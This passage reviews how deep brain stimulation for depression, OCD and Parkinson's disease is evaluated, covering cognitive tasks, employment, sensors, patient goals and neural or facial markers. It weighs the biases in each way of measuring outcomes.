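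Massachusetts General Hospital's *Novel Approach to Mental Illness*, a summary for doctors, reports that 12 patients tried the system. But in the research paper, 21 people did the MSIT, 12 of them without stimulation. Of the other nine, six received stimulation on a random schedule and three from a closed-loop controller.

On the random schedule, half the trials in a block began with a 0.6-second burst of current in or near the internal capsule. The researchers had tested different currents beforehand and reduced the strength if a participant felt anything. Participants answered faster with stimulation at three of the four sites, and no less accurately. Practice is unlikely to explain the faster answers, since participants were slower in their last unstimulated block than in their first.

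Participants could not say when the stimulation was on, but they noticed when they were performing more fluidly. Two who had earlier reported difficulty with self-control said their usual anxiety had eased. Blinding therefore did not hide the effects of the stimulation from them. Someone who notices that a task is going well may feel better and try harder, and a mood questionnaire given straight afterwards could reflect that pleasure.

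Most participants reported no change in mood, so Basu and colleagues doubt that a better mood produced the faster answers. They accept that greater motivation could have. The current might have made the effort seem more worthwhile without making participants more capable, and they say that distinguishing motivation from ability would require more sophisticated tasks.

The closed-loop controller used a simple model of reaction time:

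reaction time = baseline + extra time on interference trials + noise

After each trial, the controller re-estimated the baseline and delivered stimulation when the estimate rose above a limit set by the researchers. At both upper sites in the capsule, this lowered the baseline more than the random schedule had. But the extra time on interference trials increased significantly, whereas random stimulation at those sites had reduced it. The three participants had become quicker in general, but interference trials slowed them down more, and the MSIT tests cognitive control by measuring that slowing. With so few participants, the result may not replicate, but nothing in the controller prevented it, because the controller responded only to the baseline.

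### Two targets for OCD

In Widge's experiment the task and the symptoms did not clearly improve together. Tyagi, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Trial Directly Comparing Ventral Capsule and Anteromedial Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation*, looked at this more closely by stimulating two targets in the same people. Six patients with severe OCD received electrodes in both the ventral capsule area and the front inner part of the STN. Each patient had 12 weeks of stimulation at one target and then 12 weeks at the other, with three patients starting at each. Neither the patients nor their assessors knew which target was active.

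The researchers measured cognitive flexibility with a set-shifting task. The patient chooses between patterns, and the computer's feedback shows which choice is correct. Each pattern combines two kinds of feature, such as a shape and some lines. For the first seven stages, the correct answer depends on one kind. At the eighth it depends on the other, so the patient must stop attending to the kind of feature that worked before. The researchers counted the errors at this stage.

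| Measure | Before surgery | STN stimulation | Ventral capsule stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average OCD severity, out of 40 | 36.2 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Severity reduced by at least 35% | – | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Change in depression score from before surgery | – | Improved (P = 0.023) | Improved more (P < 0.001) |
| Change in set-shifting errors from before surgery | – | Improved (P = 0.003) | Not significant (P = 0.157) |

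OCD improved about equally at the two targets, mood improved more with ventral capsule stimulation, and flexibility improved significantly only with STN stimulation. The direct comparison of set-shifting errors between the targets was also significant (P = 0.018). (One sentence in the results section gives the STN the larger effect on mood, but the abstract and the P values both favour the ventral capsule.)

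If Tyagi and colleagues had judged the treatment by set-shifting alone, they would have concluded that STN stimulation worked and ventral capsule stimulation probably did not. That conclusion could be right if OCD scores fell with ventral capsule stimulation only because happier patients described their compulsions more favourably. The task cannot distinguish this explanation from Denys's suggestion that a better mood can itself relieve OCD, which would mean that the improvement was real at both targets.

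The study had only six patients, and one found STN stimulation so distressing that the researchers ended it early and used her scores from that point. There was also no sham stimulation after surgery. The assessment without stimulation always came first, before surgery, so a patient who had learned that the rule could switch to another feature might have expected it the next time. That could make stimulation at either target look better than no stimulation. It is less likely to explain the difference between the targets, because half the patients received stimulation at the two targets in the opposite order.

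Widge's patients improved on the MSIT with stimulation in much the same area where Tyagi's patients did not significantly improve on set-shifting. The patients, study designs and tasks all differed. Overcoming a distraction within a second and a half, as the MSIT requires, may have little to do with giving up a rule that has stopped working, as set-shifting requires, although researchers describe both as cognitive control or flexibility.

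### Speed at the expense of accuracy

People can answer faster because they work out the answer sooner or because they settle for being less sure. Psychologists often model a quick decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. A lower threshold saves time but produces more mistakes.

STN stimulation seems to make some people less cautious when a choice is difficult. In *Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007), people with Parkinson's disease learned by trial and error how often different options were correct, then chose between them. People normally slow down when two options are nearly equal, but patients with the stimulator on sped up. Their dopamine medication did not affect this, but it made them worse at learning from bad outcomes. Brown University (2011) describes later research by Frank on how parts of the brain normally work together to allow more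 time for a hard decision, a process that sometimes fails to start with stimulation.

A loss of caution can easily look like an improvement. In an invented example, a patient does the same task with the stimulator off and then on. Her average reaction time falls from 1.00 to 0.85 seconds, but her accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

| Way of scoring | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time (seconds) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
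| Wrong answers | 5% | 15% |
| Correct answers per second | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Correct minus wrong answers per second | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Correct answers per second, with a 4-second pause after each trial | 0.190 | 0.175 |

With the stimulator on, she is faster and gives more correct answers per second, a score that combines speed and accuracy, but her errors have tripled. If each error cancels out a correct answer, she scores worse than with it off. She also scores worse if there is a four-second pause after every trial, roughly as in Widge's experiment, because hurrying then saves very little of the total time. None of these scores depends on her opinion of herself, but whether stimulation counts as having helped her depends on which scoring rule the researcher chooses.

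The threshold model can show whether her ability needs to have changed at all. In its simplest form,

ln(odds of a correct answer) = 2*av*

where *a* is the threshold and *v* is how fast evidence builds up, measured against the random noise in it. Her odds of being right fall from 19 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, so the logarithm falls from 2.94 to 1.73. If *v* has stayed the same, her threshold has dropped by 41%. The time saved also fits, provided that deciding took about 0.28 seconds of her original one second and the rest went on seeing the digits and pressing the key. Stimulation could have produced the whole change by making her less careful. An automated search for the settings with the shortest reaction time would favour this one.

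The loss of accuracy in this example is far larger than anything in Widge's data. But a small loss of caution is hard to detect when people make very few errors. Widge's patients made about 35 errors in 2,016 trials in each condition. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of stimulation on the error rate runs from a decrease of 0.8 percentage points to an increase of 0.9. If stimulation had made patients slightly less careful and they had made ten extra errors as a result, the experiment would probably have missed it.

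Other evidence makes a loss of caution less likely in Widge's patients. They chose more slowly in the money game, and stimulation did not produce the pattern STN studies would predict, in which hard trials speed up more than easy ones. *Striatal stimulation enhances cognitive control and evidence processing in rodents and humans* (2024) also points to better use of evidence, in rodents and in a reanalysis of earlier human data. In *Unilateral striatal deep brain stimulation improves cognitive control*, a preprint, stimulating one side of a rodent's brain worked as well as stimulating both. Rodents don't expect the treatment to help them, so expectation cannot explain their improvement, although stimulation might still affect how hard they try.

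### Different tasks, different answers

Someone who rushes a difficult choice need not be impulsive in other ways. Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, studied delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. They offered 40 people with Parkinson's disease 66 choices between a smaller sum immediately and €20 or €30 after three, six or nine months. The researchers picked one choice at random and paid it for real. They summarised each person's choices with the formula

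subjective value = *A* / (1 + *kT*)

where *A* is the amount, *T* is the delay in months and *k* is the person's impatience. With a *k* of 0.1, €20 in six months is worth €12.50 now. With a *k* of 0.2, it is worth only €9.09.

Twenty patients had their stimulators on and 20 had them off, and half of each group had taken their medication. Neither the patients nor the experimenter who guided them through the tasks knew whether the stimulator was on. Stimulation clearly improved movement but had no significant effect on the patients' choices. The tasks had no time limit, so patients could not change their scores by moving or answering faster.

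Seinstra and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the absence of an effect. With 20 people in each condition, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was large, roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. They compared separate groups because they thought the choices were unsuitable for repeating within one or two mornings. This meant patients had no earlier answers to remember, but it made the comparison less precise than comparing each patient with themselves would have been.

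Tasks that measure impulsiveness can produce opposite results. *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation and impulsivity in Parkinson's disease* (Lo Buono, Lucà Trombetta and colleagues, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used 16 tasks. Twelve patients who had to judge moving dots under time pressure were faster but made more mistakes with STN stimulation. Ten patients who had to cancel a reaching movement did so better when both stimulators were on. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would report that stimulation weakens or strengthens self-control, depending on which task it was.

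The exact position of the stimulation matters too. Lo Buono and colleagues describe another study in which patients had to respond to one feature of an object while ignoring its location, which is also part of what makes the MSIT difficult. Stimulation low in the STN made them more impulsive than stimulation higher up. Results may also differ between studies partly because several compared operated patients with unoperated patients or healthy people.

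Repeating a task creates another problem because people improve with practice. Suppose practice alone makes everyone 30 milliseconds faster the second time. If the stimulator is always off first and on second, researchers will find a 30-millisecond benefit even if the device does nothing. If they reverse the order, practice will hide a real benefit of the same size. Testing half the patients in each order cancels the practice effect on average, as does a randomised comparison with a sham group that practises equally. Neither method will fully correct the result if stimulation changes how much people learn from practice.

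### Whether the task measures the patient's problem

A person with depression may have stopped sleeping, working or looking forward to anything. Patients usually seek brain surgery for problems like these, not because they are slow to pick out the odd digit in the MSIT. If stimulation makes a patient faster at the task and no less accurate, her cognitive control may really have improved, but her doctors can't tell from this whether her depression has lifted.

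Widge and colleagues found no clear relationship between changes in reaction time and changes in depression. They suggest that the MSIT, which they had chosen because it gives strong effects in individual people, might have missed one because it produces few errors. In another study they cite, which used a harder task, performance did follow clinical improvement. The depression scale could also be at fault, since it relies heavily on the patient's own account. Researchers who want to check a task against the illness usually have to use the ratings they hoped the task would replace.

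Reaction time does not depend on anyone's judgment, but it is not an independent measure of depression if stimulation can shorten it without relieving depression. It might still be a fairly independent measure of cognitive control if researchers could rule out changes in movement, caution and effort.

Basu and colleagues suggest treating cognitive control directly, whatever the patient's diagnosis. That would make the task much more relevant, but only if better control is valuable in itself or leads to something patients value. Massachusetts General Hospital notes that there are no well-established clinical scales for cognitive control, and Basu and colleagues say future trials must test whether the gains carry over to everyday life. The link to recovery is also tentative. According to *mPFC axons drive cognitive control enhancement during striatal stimulation*, a preprint on rodents, stimulation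 of this area "may work in part" by improving cognitive control.

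## Work, relationships and other functional outcomes

Doctors can also judge brain stimulation by what happens in a patient's life afterwards, such as whether she returns to work, stays out of hospital, avoids debt or leaves the house more. Researchers call these functional outcomes, but they use the same term for questionnaires about daily life, and stimulation can distort the answers to those much more easily.

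On the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, patients rate from 0 to 8 how much their problem interferes with work, housework, leisure and relationships, and nobody checks whether they went to work. For the Schwab and England scale, common in Parkinson's disease, an interviewer asks about the past week and scores the patient's independence from 0 to 100%. On either scale, a patient who has become more easily satisfied can appear to function better without doing anything differently. A payslip or an admission record does not depend on the patient's opinion. Researchers often ask patients whether they have a job instead of checking such records, but mood affects that answer far less than it affects the answer to "How well do you manage at work?"

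### Better movement without a better working life

Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before STN stimulation and again 18 to 24 months after surgery, using rating scales and long, unstructured interviews. Movement improved markedly, as did scores for daily activities and quality of life, but social adjustment did not. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before surgery went back to work.

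Agid and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease*, describe the same contrast two years after surgery. Schüpbach co-wrote the paper, and it may describe the same patients as his own, so the two should not count as independent findings. Schüpbach's team also had no comparison group. Parkinson's disease gets worse over time, so some of the seven who did not return to work might have stopped anyway. Couples living with a long illness also quarrel when neither partner has a stimulator.

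A randomised trial called EARLYSTIM provides a comparison group. It assigned 251 French and German patients aged 60 or under to STN stimulation plus medication or to medication alone. Stoker, Krack and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Brain Stimulation Impact on Social and Occupational Functioning in Parkinson's Disease*, analysed how they were living two years later. (Stoker works for Medtronic, which makes stimulators.)

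| Measure | Stimulation plus medication | Medication alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in social and occupational functioning, on a 100-point scale | +7.8 | −2.0 |
| Working at the start | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Working after two years | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| Still working, among those working at the start | 69% | 54% |
| Rated themselves unable to work, at the start and after two years | 22%, then 28% | 27%, then 36% |

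Scores on the functioning scale were clearly better with stimulation (P < 0.001), but the proportion of patients in work did not differ significantly. Patients knew whether they had had brain surgery, so hope could have improved their scores.

Stimulation may still have affected whether people worked. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups runs from 8 percentage points in favour of medication alone to 16 in favour of stimulation. Among those already working, the difference in how many kept working almost reached significance (P = 0.052), and Stoker and colleagues point out that this comparison was too small to detect a meaningful effect. The percentages also imply that about eight people on medication alone took up work during the trial, compared with about one in the stimulation group, unless missing answers explain the discrepancy. Some of this work may have been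 unpaid, because the trial counted commitments such as regularly looking after grandchildren.

Doctors rated significantly fewer patients in the stimulation group as unable to work after two years (P = 0.003), but the patients' own ratings did not differ between groups (P = 0.586). Patients whose doctors rated them more able than they rated themselves were more apathetic. Stoker and colleagues suggest that doctors may be guided by the absence of tremor or slowness, while patients are more aware of lacking motivation. The apathetic patients may have underestimated their ability to work, or their doctors may have overlooked a real obstacle to holding a job.

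A more recent study from Turin is more encouraging about work. Imbalzano, Montanaro and colleagues (2026), in *Socio‐Occupational Functioning after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, interviewed 34 patients between 9 and 18 months after surgery. Of the 20 who had worked before surgery, only three had stopped, two of them through retirement, but ten had changed their duties. Patients rated their social and working lives at 7.7 out of 10 on average, even though their apathy was significantly higher than before surgery.

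That rating cannot show improvement, because the researchers held the interview only once. The patients rated their family relationships at 7.9, and only three had lost an important relationship, which seems hard to reconcile with marital conflict in 17 of 24 couples. But a long, open interview can bring out quarrels that a rating out of ten does not. The Turin patients also gave their answers to the neuropsychologist who carried out their routine assessments, and some may have answered more favourably out of politeness.

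Stimulation may help people keep a job more than it helps them find a new one. Deli, Balás and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Brain Stimulation Can Preserve Working Status in Parkinson's Disease*, reviewed the records of 40 patients under 60, half of whom had a job when they had surgery. Stoker and colleagues take the results to suggest that stimulation may help working patients stay in work. In *Deep brain stimulation in Early Onset Parkinson's disease*, 15 of 46 patients worked before surgery and 15 a year later, although two fewer worked full-time. Of the 31 without work a year later, 28 had retired early because of their illness.

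### Why employment is a slow and imprecise measure

Many patients have left work long before they receive a stimulator. *Time to workforce exit after a Parkinson's disease diagnosis* reports that people with Parkinson's disease are rarely still working ten years after diagnosis. Stoker and colleagues note that surgery typically comes 11 to 13 years after patients start medication. *Long-term effects of STN DBS on mood* (Kaiser, Kryspin-Exner and colleagues, 2008) followed 33 patients in Vienna, of whom only three had jobs before surgery and 27 were drawing pensions. The patients' ratings of their mood and social functioning improved for a year and had returned to their starting level by three years, but so few patients worked that employment could hardly have reflected either change.

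Jobs also depend on employers, partners and money. A man may give up work because his wife earns enough for both of them, or stay in an exhausting job because nobody else can pay the rent. Imbalzano and colleagues warn that Italy's disability support may have affected whether their patients returned to work. In a randomised trial, such influences are mostly ordinary noise, but noise makes a trial expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

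*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions in work. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 380 patients per group, three times as many as in EARLYSTIM. Detecting the four-point difference in that trial would take about 2,400. National registers, which several Nordic countries maintain, could supply such numbers without relying on questionnaires, although a register does not randomise anyone.

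Some influences on employment can also differ between the groups. A doctor who sees that a patient's tremor has gone may decide he is fit for work and decline to support his claim for a disability pension. The patient may then stay in his job because of the doctor's opinion, however badly he is coping. Hospital admissions have a similar weakness, because a stimulator can itself cause them. A patient whose wound heals badly after surgery may be readmitted even if her illness has improved.

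None of these records can help a clinician choose between 3 and 3.5 volts. A programming session may cover several settings within an hour, but the effects of any setting on a job or marriage can take months to appear. By then the clinician may have changed both the stimulation and the medication several times.

### Phones and activity sensors

Sensors in phones and watches produce results much faster. Inactivity is a key symptom of depression. In *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, Kim, Bein and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which step counts and time away from home predicted relapse and poor response to psychosocial treatment. *Use of Passive Sensing in Psychotherapy Studies in Late Life* adds that sensors can capture changes that weekly rating scales miss. Both papers support using sensors to track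 depression, but they concern treatment without brain stimulation, so they leave open how well a step count would work when stimulation directly affects movement and motivation.

Phone sensors can record a patient's activity only when she has the phone with her. *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)* reports how much data 623 people in a depression study supplied through their phones. For the gyroscope, which detects rotation, 47% supplied no more than a quarter of the possible data, and 12% supplied more than three-quarters. Reassuringly, completeness did not clearly differ between people with and without marked depression at the start of the study. But stimulation could change how often a patient carries her phone. If she walks 6,000 steps a day both before and after treatment, but carries her phone for half of those steps before and nine-tenths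 after, her recorded count will rise from 3,000 to 5,400.

A watch that stays on the wrist avoids that problem and can record behaviour more closely tied to the illness. *Deep learning in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review, describes a smartwatch system that used features of people's movements, such as repetitiveness, to distinguish compulsive hand washing from similar ordinary behaviour with 84% accuracy.

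Suppose a woman washes her hands 30 times a day, 20 of them compulsively, and the watch classifies 84% of both compulsive and ordinary washes correctly. It will count about 18 compulsive washes. If stimulation changes how she moves her hands, so that the watch classifies only half of the compulsive washes correctly, the count will fall to about 12. She will appear to have improved by more than a third while washing just as often. This is differential measurement error, even though nobody has rated her symptoms. Researchers could check for it by filming some of her washing before and after treatment and comparing the films with the watch's counts.

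### When more activity is a side effect

An accurate count can mislead too, because stimulation can increase activity without relieving the illness. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* describes people with severe OCD as avoiding things and those who respond to treatment as balanced in their activities and sleep. With too much stimulation, patients can become disinhibited, approach things excessively and need less sleep. If a severely ill man takes 2,000 steps a day, a recovered one 7,000 and an overstimulated one 14,000, a score that rewards more steps will rank the overstimulated man first. The Australian woman who walked 10 kilometres soon after her operation would also have scored highly.

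Researchers could instead compare activity with the person's usual level before the illness, if they know it, and also look at sleep. A sudden rise in activity with four hours' sleep a night should worry a clinician, but would look like progress if step counts were the only measure.

Work and money raise the same problem. A patient who starts two businesses within a month of a change in stimulation settings counts as employed, and his spending may at first look like renewed interest in life. His debts could show that he is being reckless, but perhaps not until he misses a payment. Debt is also ambiguous, because a patient who has recovered may sensibly borrow to retrain. Relationships are even harder to score. A patient may divorce because she has become impulsive, or because she is finally well enough to leave an unhappy marriage.

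Activity and social life can also move in opposite directions. *Various neuromodulation methods including Deep Brain Stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle* reports on one depressed patient after 20 months of stimulation in a pathway involved in reward. The patient's score on an activity questionnaire had risen by 93% and their score on a depression questionnaire had improved by 18%, but their score for social support had fallen from 56 to 31 out of 100. All three scores came from the patient, who also had other treatments, so the case is weak evidence about the cause. Still, a researcher who asked only about activity would have missed the large fall in social support.

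### Judging treatment by the patient's own goals

Whether a new business or a divorce counts as success depends partly on what the patient wanted. In *Beyond Mere Symptom Relief in Deep Brain Stimulation*, Kubu and Ford (2012) argue that clinicians have an ethical duty to find out what each patient wants and to track it over time. They would keep the usual symptom and quality-of-life scores, add measures of functioning and of the patient's own goals, and have specialists from several disciplines review the results together.

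Kubu later tested part of this approach with 52 Parkinson's patients. Cleveland Clinic's *What Do Patients Want from DBS for Parkinson’s Disease?* explains that each patient ranked three symptom goals and three behavioural goals before surgery, then rated on a 10-point scale how far they were from achieving them. The behavioural goals most often concerned hobbies, followed by social life, work and everyday tasks. Ratings improved at three and six months, as did the standard clinical measures.

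Most of the patients' ratings correlated with one another but not with the standard measures. Cleveland Clinic, where the study took place, presents this as a sign that goals provide new information. They may, but the same pattern would appear if cheerful patients rated all their goals more favourably. *The Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation in Dystonia* describes a similar method used with 15 patients, whose priorities included sitting comfortably and using a communication device. After a year, performance had improved on 32 of 45 priorities and satisfaction on 31. The two ratings correlated closely (0.86), so each added little to the other.

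Goals also change during treatment. Kubu, Frazier and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' shifting goals for deep brain stimulation and informed consent*, found that three months after surgery, 81% of patients had changed the order of their three symptom goals and 77% the order of their three behavioural goals. Both figures are close to what chance would produce, because three goals can go in six orders and patients who ranked them at random the second time would change the order 83% of the time. Some patients may have had three goals that mattered about equally.

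Symptoms that improved tended to become less important to patients, so the symptom goals did not change purely at random. Once a man's hands stop shaking, he may reasonably care more about his balance. Changes in the behavioural goals were not related to improvement, and Kubu and colleagues suggest that stimulation does not affect goals closer to a person's core values. The result only weakly supports that conclusion, because priorities could also change without any relation to improvement if the current directly altered what people cared about. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients who ranked their goals twice without having surgery.

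Patients may not realise that their goals have changed. Nam, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *Patient selected goals and satisfaction after bilateral subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, asked 75 patients to list three goals before surgery and to restate them six months later. Eighty per cent could not restate them accurately. More patients named tremor at six months than before surgery, and fewer named problems with walking. If people tend to remember the goals they achieved, asking them afterwards whether they got what they wanted will make the treatment look better than it was.

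In Nam's study, patients' satisfaction correlated with how far they felt they had achieved the goals they restated (0.64), but not with the change in their motor scores (0.10). Greater contentment could have raised both satisfaction and the ratings of achievement, so goals are not necessarily the better measure.

Clinicians can reduce these problems by writing the goals down before surgery and scoring the original list even if the patient later adds new goals. They can also ask why a goal changed and whether it changed soon after an adjustment to the stimulator. Response shift can still affect how patients rate a vague goal such as "a better family life". A goal such as driving to a daughter's house every Sunday is easier to check because the daughter can confirm the visits.

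## Neural and facial markers of recovery

Recording brain activity takes minutes and doesn't require the patient to judge anything. If some pattern in the recording changed when depression lifted, doctors could use it to adjust stimulation long before the patient went back to work. Computers can also measure facial movements on film in finer detail than an interviewer can. Researchers call such measurements markers.

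Neural and facial markers don't record the patient's opinion directly, but they can still reflect it, because researchers usually use rating scales to train computers to recognize recovery. Stimulation also acts on the tissue researchers record from, so the signal can change even if the illness does not.

### A marker from the cingulate cortex

In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the region beneath the front of the corpus callosum, which Holtzheimer's trial had targeted, in ten people with treatment-resistant depression. The implanted device could also record brain activity. After 24 weeks, nine patients had responded and seven were in remission. The study had no sham group.

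Each week the team recorded local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of nearby brain tissue, for about seven and a half minutes with stimulation on and about as long with it off. They analysed only the recordings made with stimulation off, because the current interferes with the recording. Faults in the prototype device and changes to the protocol left the team with usable recordings from six patients. Five had recovered in the usual way. The sixth had relapsed, and the team set that patient's data aside as a test.

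They built the marker in four steps:

1. They labelled all recordings from weeks 1 to 4 "sick" and all those from weeks 21 to 24 "stable response", based on the weekly Hamilton scores (HDRS).
2. They cut the recordings into ten-second pieces and described each with 20 numbers, such as the strength of different rhythms on each side of the brain. A neural network learned to tell the two labels apart in four patients and then classified the fifth, with each patient taking a turn as the fifth.
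3. A second pair of networks compressed the 20 numbers into a few, one of which captured the differences that the classifier relied on. This number, rescaled to run from 0 (well) to 1 (sick), is the marker.
4. They calculated the marker for weeks 5 to 20, which they had not used for training, and compared it with each patient's state according to the HDRS.

The classifier in the second step had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87. This is the chance that it will rank a randomly chosen "sick" recording as sicker than a randomly chosen "stable response" one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For the marker in weeks 5 to 20, the AUC was 0.94, averaged over four patients because the fifth had already recovered by week 5. (The paper describes this as matching the HDRS over 90% of the time, but an AUC measures ranking, not the share of weeks classified correctly.)

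The AUC of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it seems. The team counted each patient as sick until a particular week and as stable from then on, so the date alone would separate sick weeks from stable ones with an AUC of 1 in every patient. Any signal that drifted steadily in the right direction over the six months would also do well, whatever caused the drift.

Brain recordings can drift over time. Fleeting and colleagues report that in Parkinson's disease, the beta rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus takes about four weeks to settle after surgery. They also show a recording in which the rhythm drifted over 60 days for unexplained reasons. The cingulate cortex may behave differently, but researchers can't assume that a change in its recordings between the first month and the sixth reflects recovery.

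### What a classifier learns from its labels

A classifier trained on HDRS labels learns to predict the HDRS. If the labels contain a systematic error that correlates with something in the recording, the classifier will learn the error too.

Suppose that researchers have 200 recordings, half labelled sick and half labelled well. All the sick labels are correct. Of the 100 recordings labelled well, 70 come from patients who have recovered and 30 from patients who are still ill but whom stimulation has made more cheerful about their symptoms. Now compare two markers:

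| | Agrees with the HDRS labels | Correct about the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that reproduces the labels | 200 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Marker that follows the illness | 170 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

Researchers who judged the markers by their agreement with the HDRS would choose the worse one. Testing on new patients would not help if stimulation affected those patients' answers in the same way. Random mistakes in the labels do less harm, because they are not correlated with anything in the recordings.

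Alagapan's labels could be systematically biased in several ways, since the trial was open-label and an HDRS score depends largely on what the patient says. An independent rater gave the scores, but the patients' hopes could still affect them. The five typical responders' scores had also fallen by an average of 4.4 points between the assessments before surgery and the start of regular stimulation.

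However, the labels distinguish extremes. In the last four weeks, the five patients averaged 6.9 points, and they could have scored more than 4 points higher and still counted as responding. A small bias would therefore have changed few labels. Only a large bias, sustained for a month, would have made patients who were still severely depressed look well.

### Evidence that the marker follows recovery

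The patient who relapsed provides the best evidence for the marker. They began regular stimulation with an HDRS score below 8 and became ill again about four months later. The marker, which the team had built without this patient's data, rose above 0.5 in week 12, five weeks before the HDRS showed the relapse in week 17. Steady drift or the accumulated effect of the current can't easily explain the rise, because the marker had fallen in the five patients who recovered.

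This evidence comes from only one patient, and the researchers made the comparison after the relapse. A false alarm in week 12 could have come before an unrelated relapse by chance. The marker agreed with the HDRS in 75% of this patient's 24 weeks, so they disagreed in about six, and the five weeks of early warning would account for most of those. Whether those five weeks count as errors or as early detection depends on which measure was right.

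In another patient, the marker indicated stable recovery in week 13, but the HDRS did not do so until week 20. The individual HDRS items showed that anxiety was contributing more to the total while the score for depressed mood had stayed constant. Her psychiatrist noted that she feared what losing her depression would mean. Alagapan and colleagues conclude that the marker had correctly separated depression from anxiety. They may be right, but in both disagreements they decided that the marker was correct after seeing the results. Such disagreements can be evidence against the marker only if researchers decide beforehand what would count as an error.

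The recordings also show different early and later effects of stimulation. Compared with the last week before regular stimulation, low-beta activity on the left side was lower in the first month and higher in the sixth in all five patients. The P value for each change was 0.031, the smallest this one-sided test can give with five patients. Earlier studies had found that brief stimulation during surgery reduced beta activity. If the marker reflected only this immediate effect, beta activity should have stayed low.

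Brain scans taken before surgery provide a check that doesn't depend on the HDRS, and neither stimulation nor a cheerful mood could have altered them. Patients with more damage to the white matter around the target took longer to reach stable recovery, as measured by the marker. But the analysis tested many brain regions in very few patients, without correcting for the number of tests. Damaged fibres might also carry the current differently and so delay a change in the signal, whether or not the patient recovers.

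### Recording from the tissue being stimulated

Even a marker trained on perfect labels could fail to be independent, because there is a direct route from the current to the score:

stimulation → activity near the electrode → marker

Alagapan and colleagues analysed eight increases in voltage. A week after an increase, the marker had moved towards "well" by an average of 0.18 (P = 0.039), while HDRS scores had not changed significantly (P = 0.151). The researchers see this as a sign that the marker responds to treatment, and the brain may start to recover before symptoms improve. But the result would look the same if a higher voltage altered the signal without affecting the depression.

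Psychiatrists raised the voltage partly in response to HDRS scores, so some increases probably followed bad weeks, and the marker might have improved the next week anyway. The team showed that it improved more after an increase than after randomly chosen weeks without one, but those weeks were not necessarily bad. Voltage could also have influenced the original classifier. The five typical responders started at 3.5 volts and ended at an average of 4.4, so the recordings labelled "stable response" were generally made at a higher voltage.

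Alagapan and colleagues recorded with the stimulator off to remove electrical interference, and they discarded the first ten seconds, while the signal settled. But these recordings still reflect any changes that months of stimulation have made to the tissue. The team thinks such changes probably help bring about lasting recovery, but some could be harmless by-products of the current. To tell the two apart, researchers need patients who stay depressed through six months of stimulation and patients who recover without it. All five patients used to build the marker had six months of stimulation and recovered.

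### Filmed faces

The same team filmed the weekly psychiatric interviews and used software to measure facial movements, gaze and head position. Because faces differ so much, the team trained a separate classifier for each patient, again to distinguish the first four weeks from the last four. The average AUC was 0.95. In the weeks between, the face scores tended to change along with the brain marker, and patients who reached stable recovery early on the brain marker tended to do so on the face score too.

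Alagapan and colleagues treat the facial data as independent confirmation. The computer analysed these data separately from the brain recordings, but both classifiers used the same labels and so could have learned the same bias. The order in which patients recovered is stronger evidence, since drift common to all of them would not produce it. But the dates of the voltage increases also differed between patients, so the stimulation might have changed both scores.

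Stimulation can also affect facial movement directly. The cingulum bundle, one of the fibre tracts the team targeted, includes pathways to the nerve cells that control muscles around the eyes and forehead, and movements in this part of the face dominated the changes they found. The researchers suggest that emotional expression had returned to normal, as it should in recovery, but current in those pathways could make a face livelier without relieving the depression.

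Studies of OCD show that facial expression can change closely with stimulation. Cohn (2018) filmed one patient during surgery and another three months afterwards, with stimulation on and off. Both looked markedly more positive with stimulation on, and their expressions flattened when it was off. The software used to measure their expressions was trained on 160 people without OCD, so the patients' own ratings could not have biased it. It may have measured their expressions accurately, but expressions that change when a doctor turns stimulation on or off are a poor guide to recovery from an illness that takes months to improve.

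*Facial Action Units and Head Dynamics in Longitudinal Interviews* (Darzi, Provenza and colleagues, 2021) reported that facial and head movements predicted 61% of the variation in OCD severity, 59% in depression scores and 37% in the energy delivered by the stimulator. The study had only five patients, according to the review *A Non-Invasive Approach for Facial Action Unit Extraction*. Energy and symptoms may have changed together over the months, so the 37% figure does not prove that stimulation directly affected the face. But if facial and head movements partly predict the dose, a model that uses them to measure symptoms could misclassify a higher dose as recovery.

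NINDS, the US institute that funded Alagapan's study, says in its statement *Researchers discover biomarker for tracking depression recovery* that more research is needed to determine whether video can reliably predict a patient's state. Alagapan and colleagues likewise present their facial classifiers as descriptive, because they could not build one that worked for everybody.

### Theta activity in the bed nucleus

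Wang and colleagues, whose Shanghai trial had a blinded sham phase, looked for markers in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. They recorded from 17 patients at rest, shortly after surgery and before regular stimulation began. Patients with a weaker theta rhythm in the bed nucleus later improved more. Theta strength accounted for 55% of the variation in HDRS improvement at three months and also predicted improvement at six months and a year.

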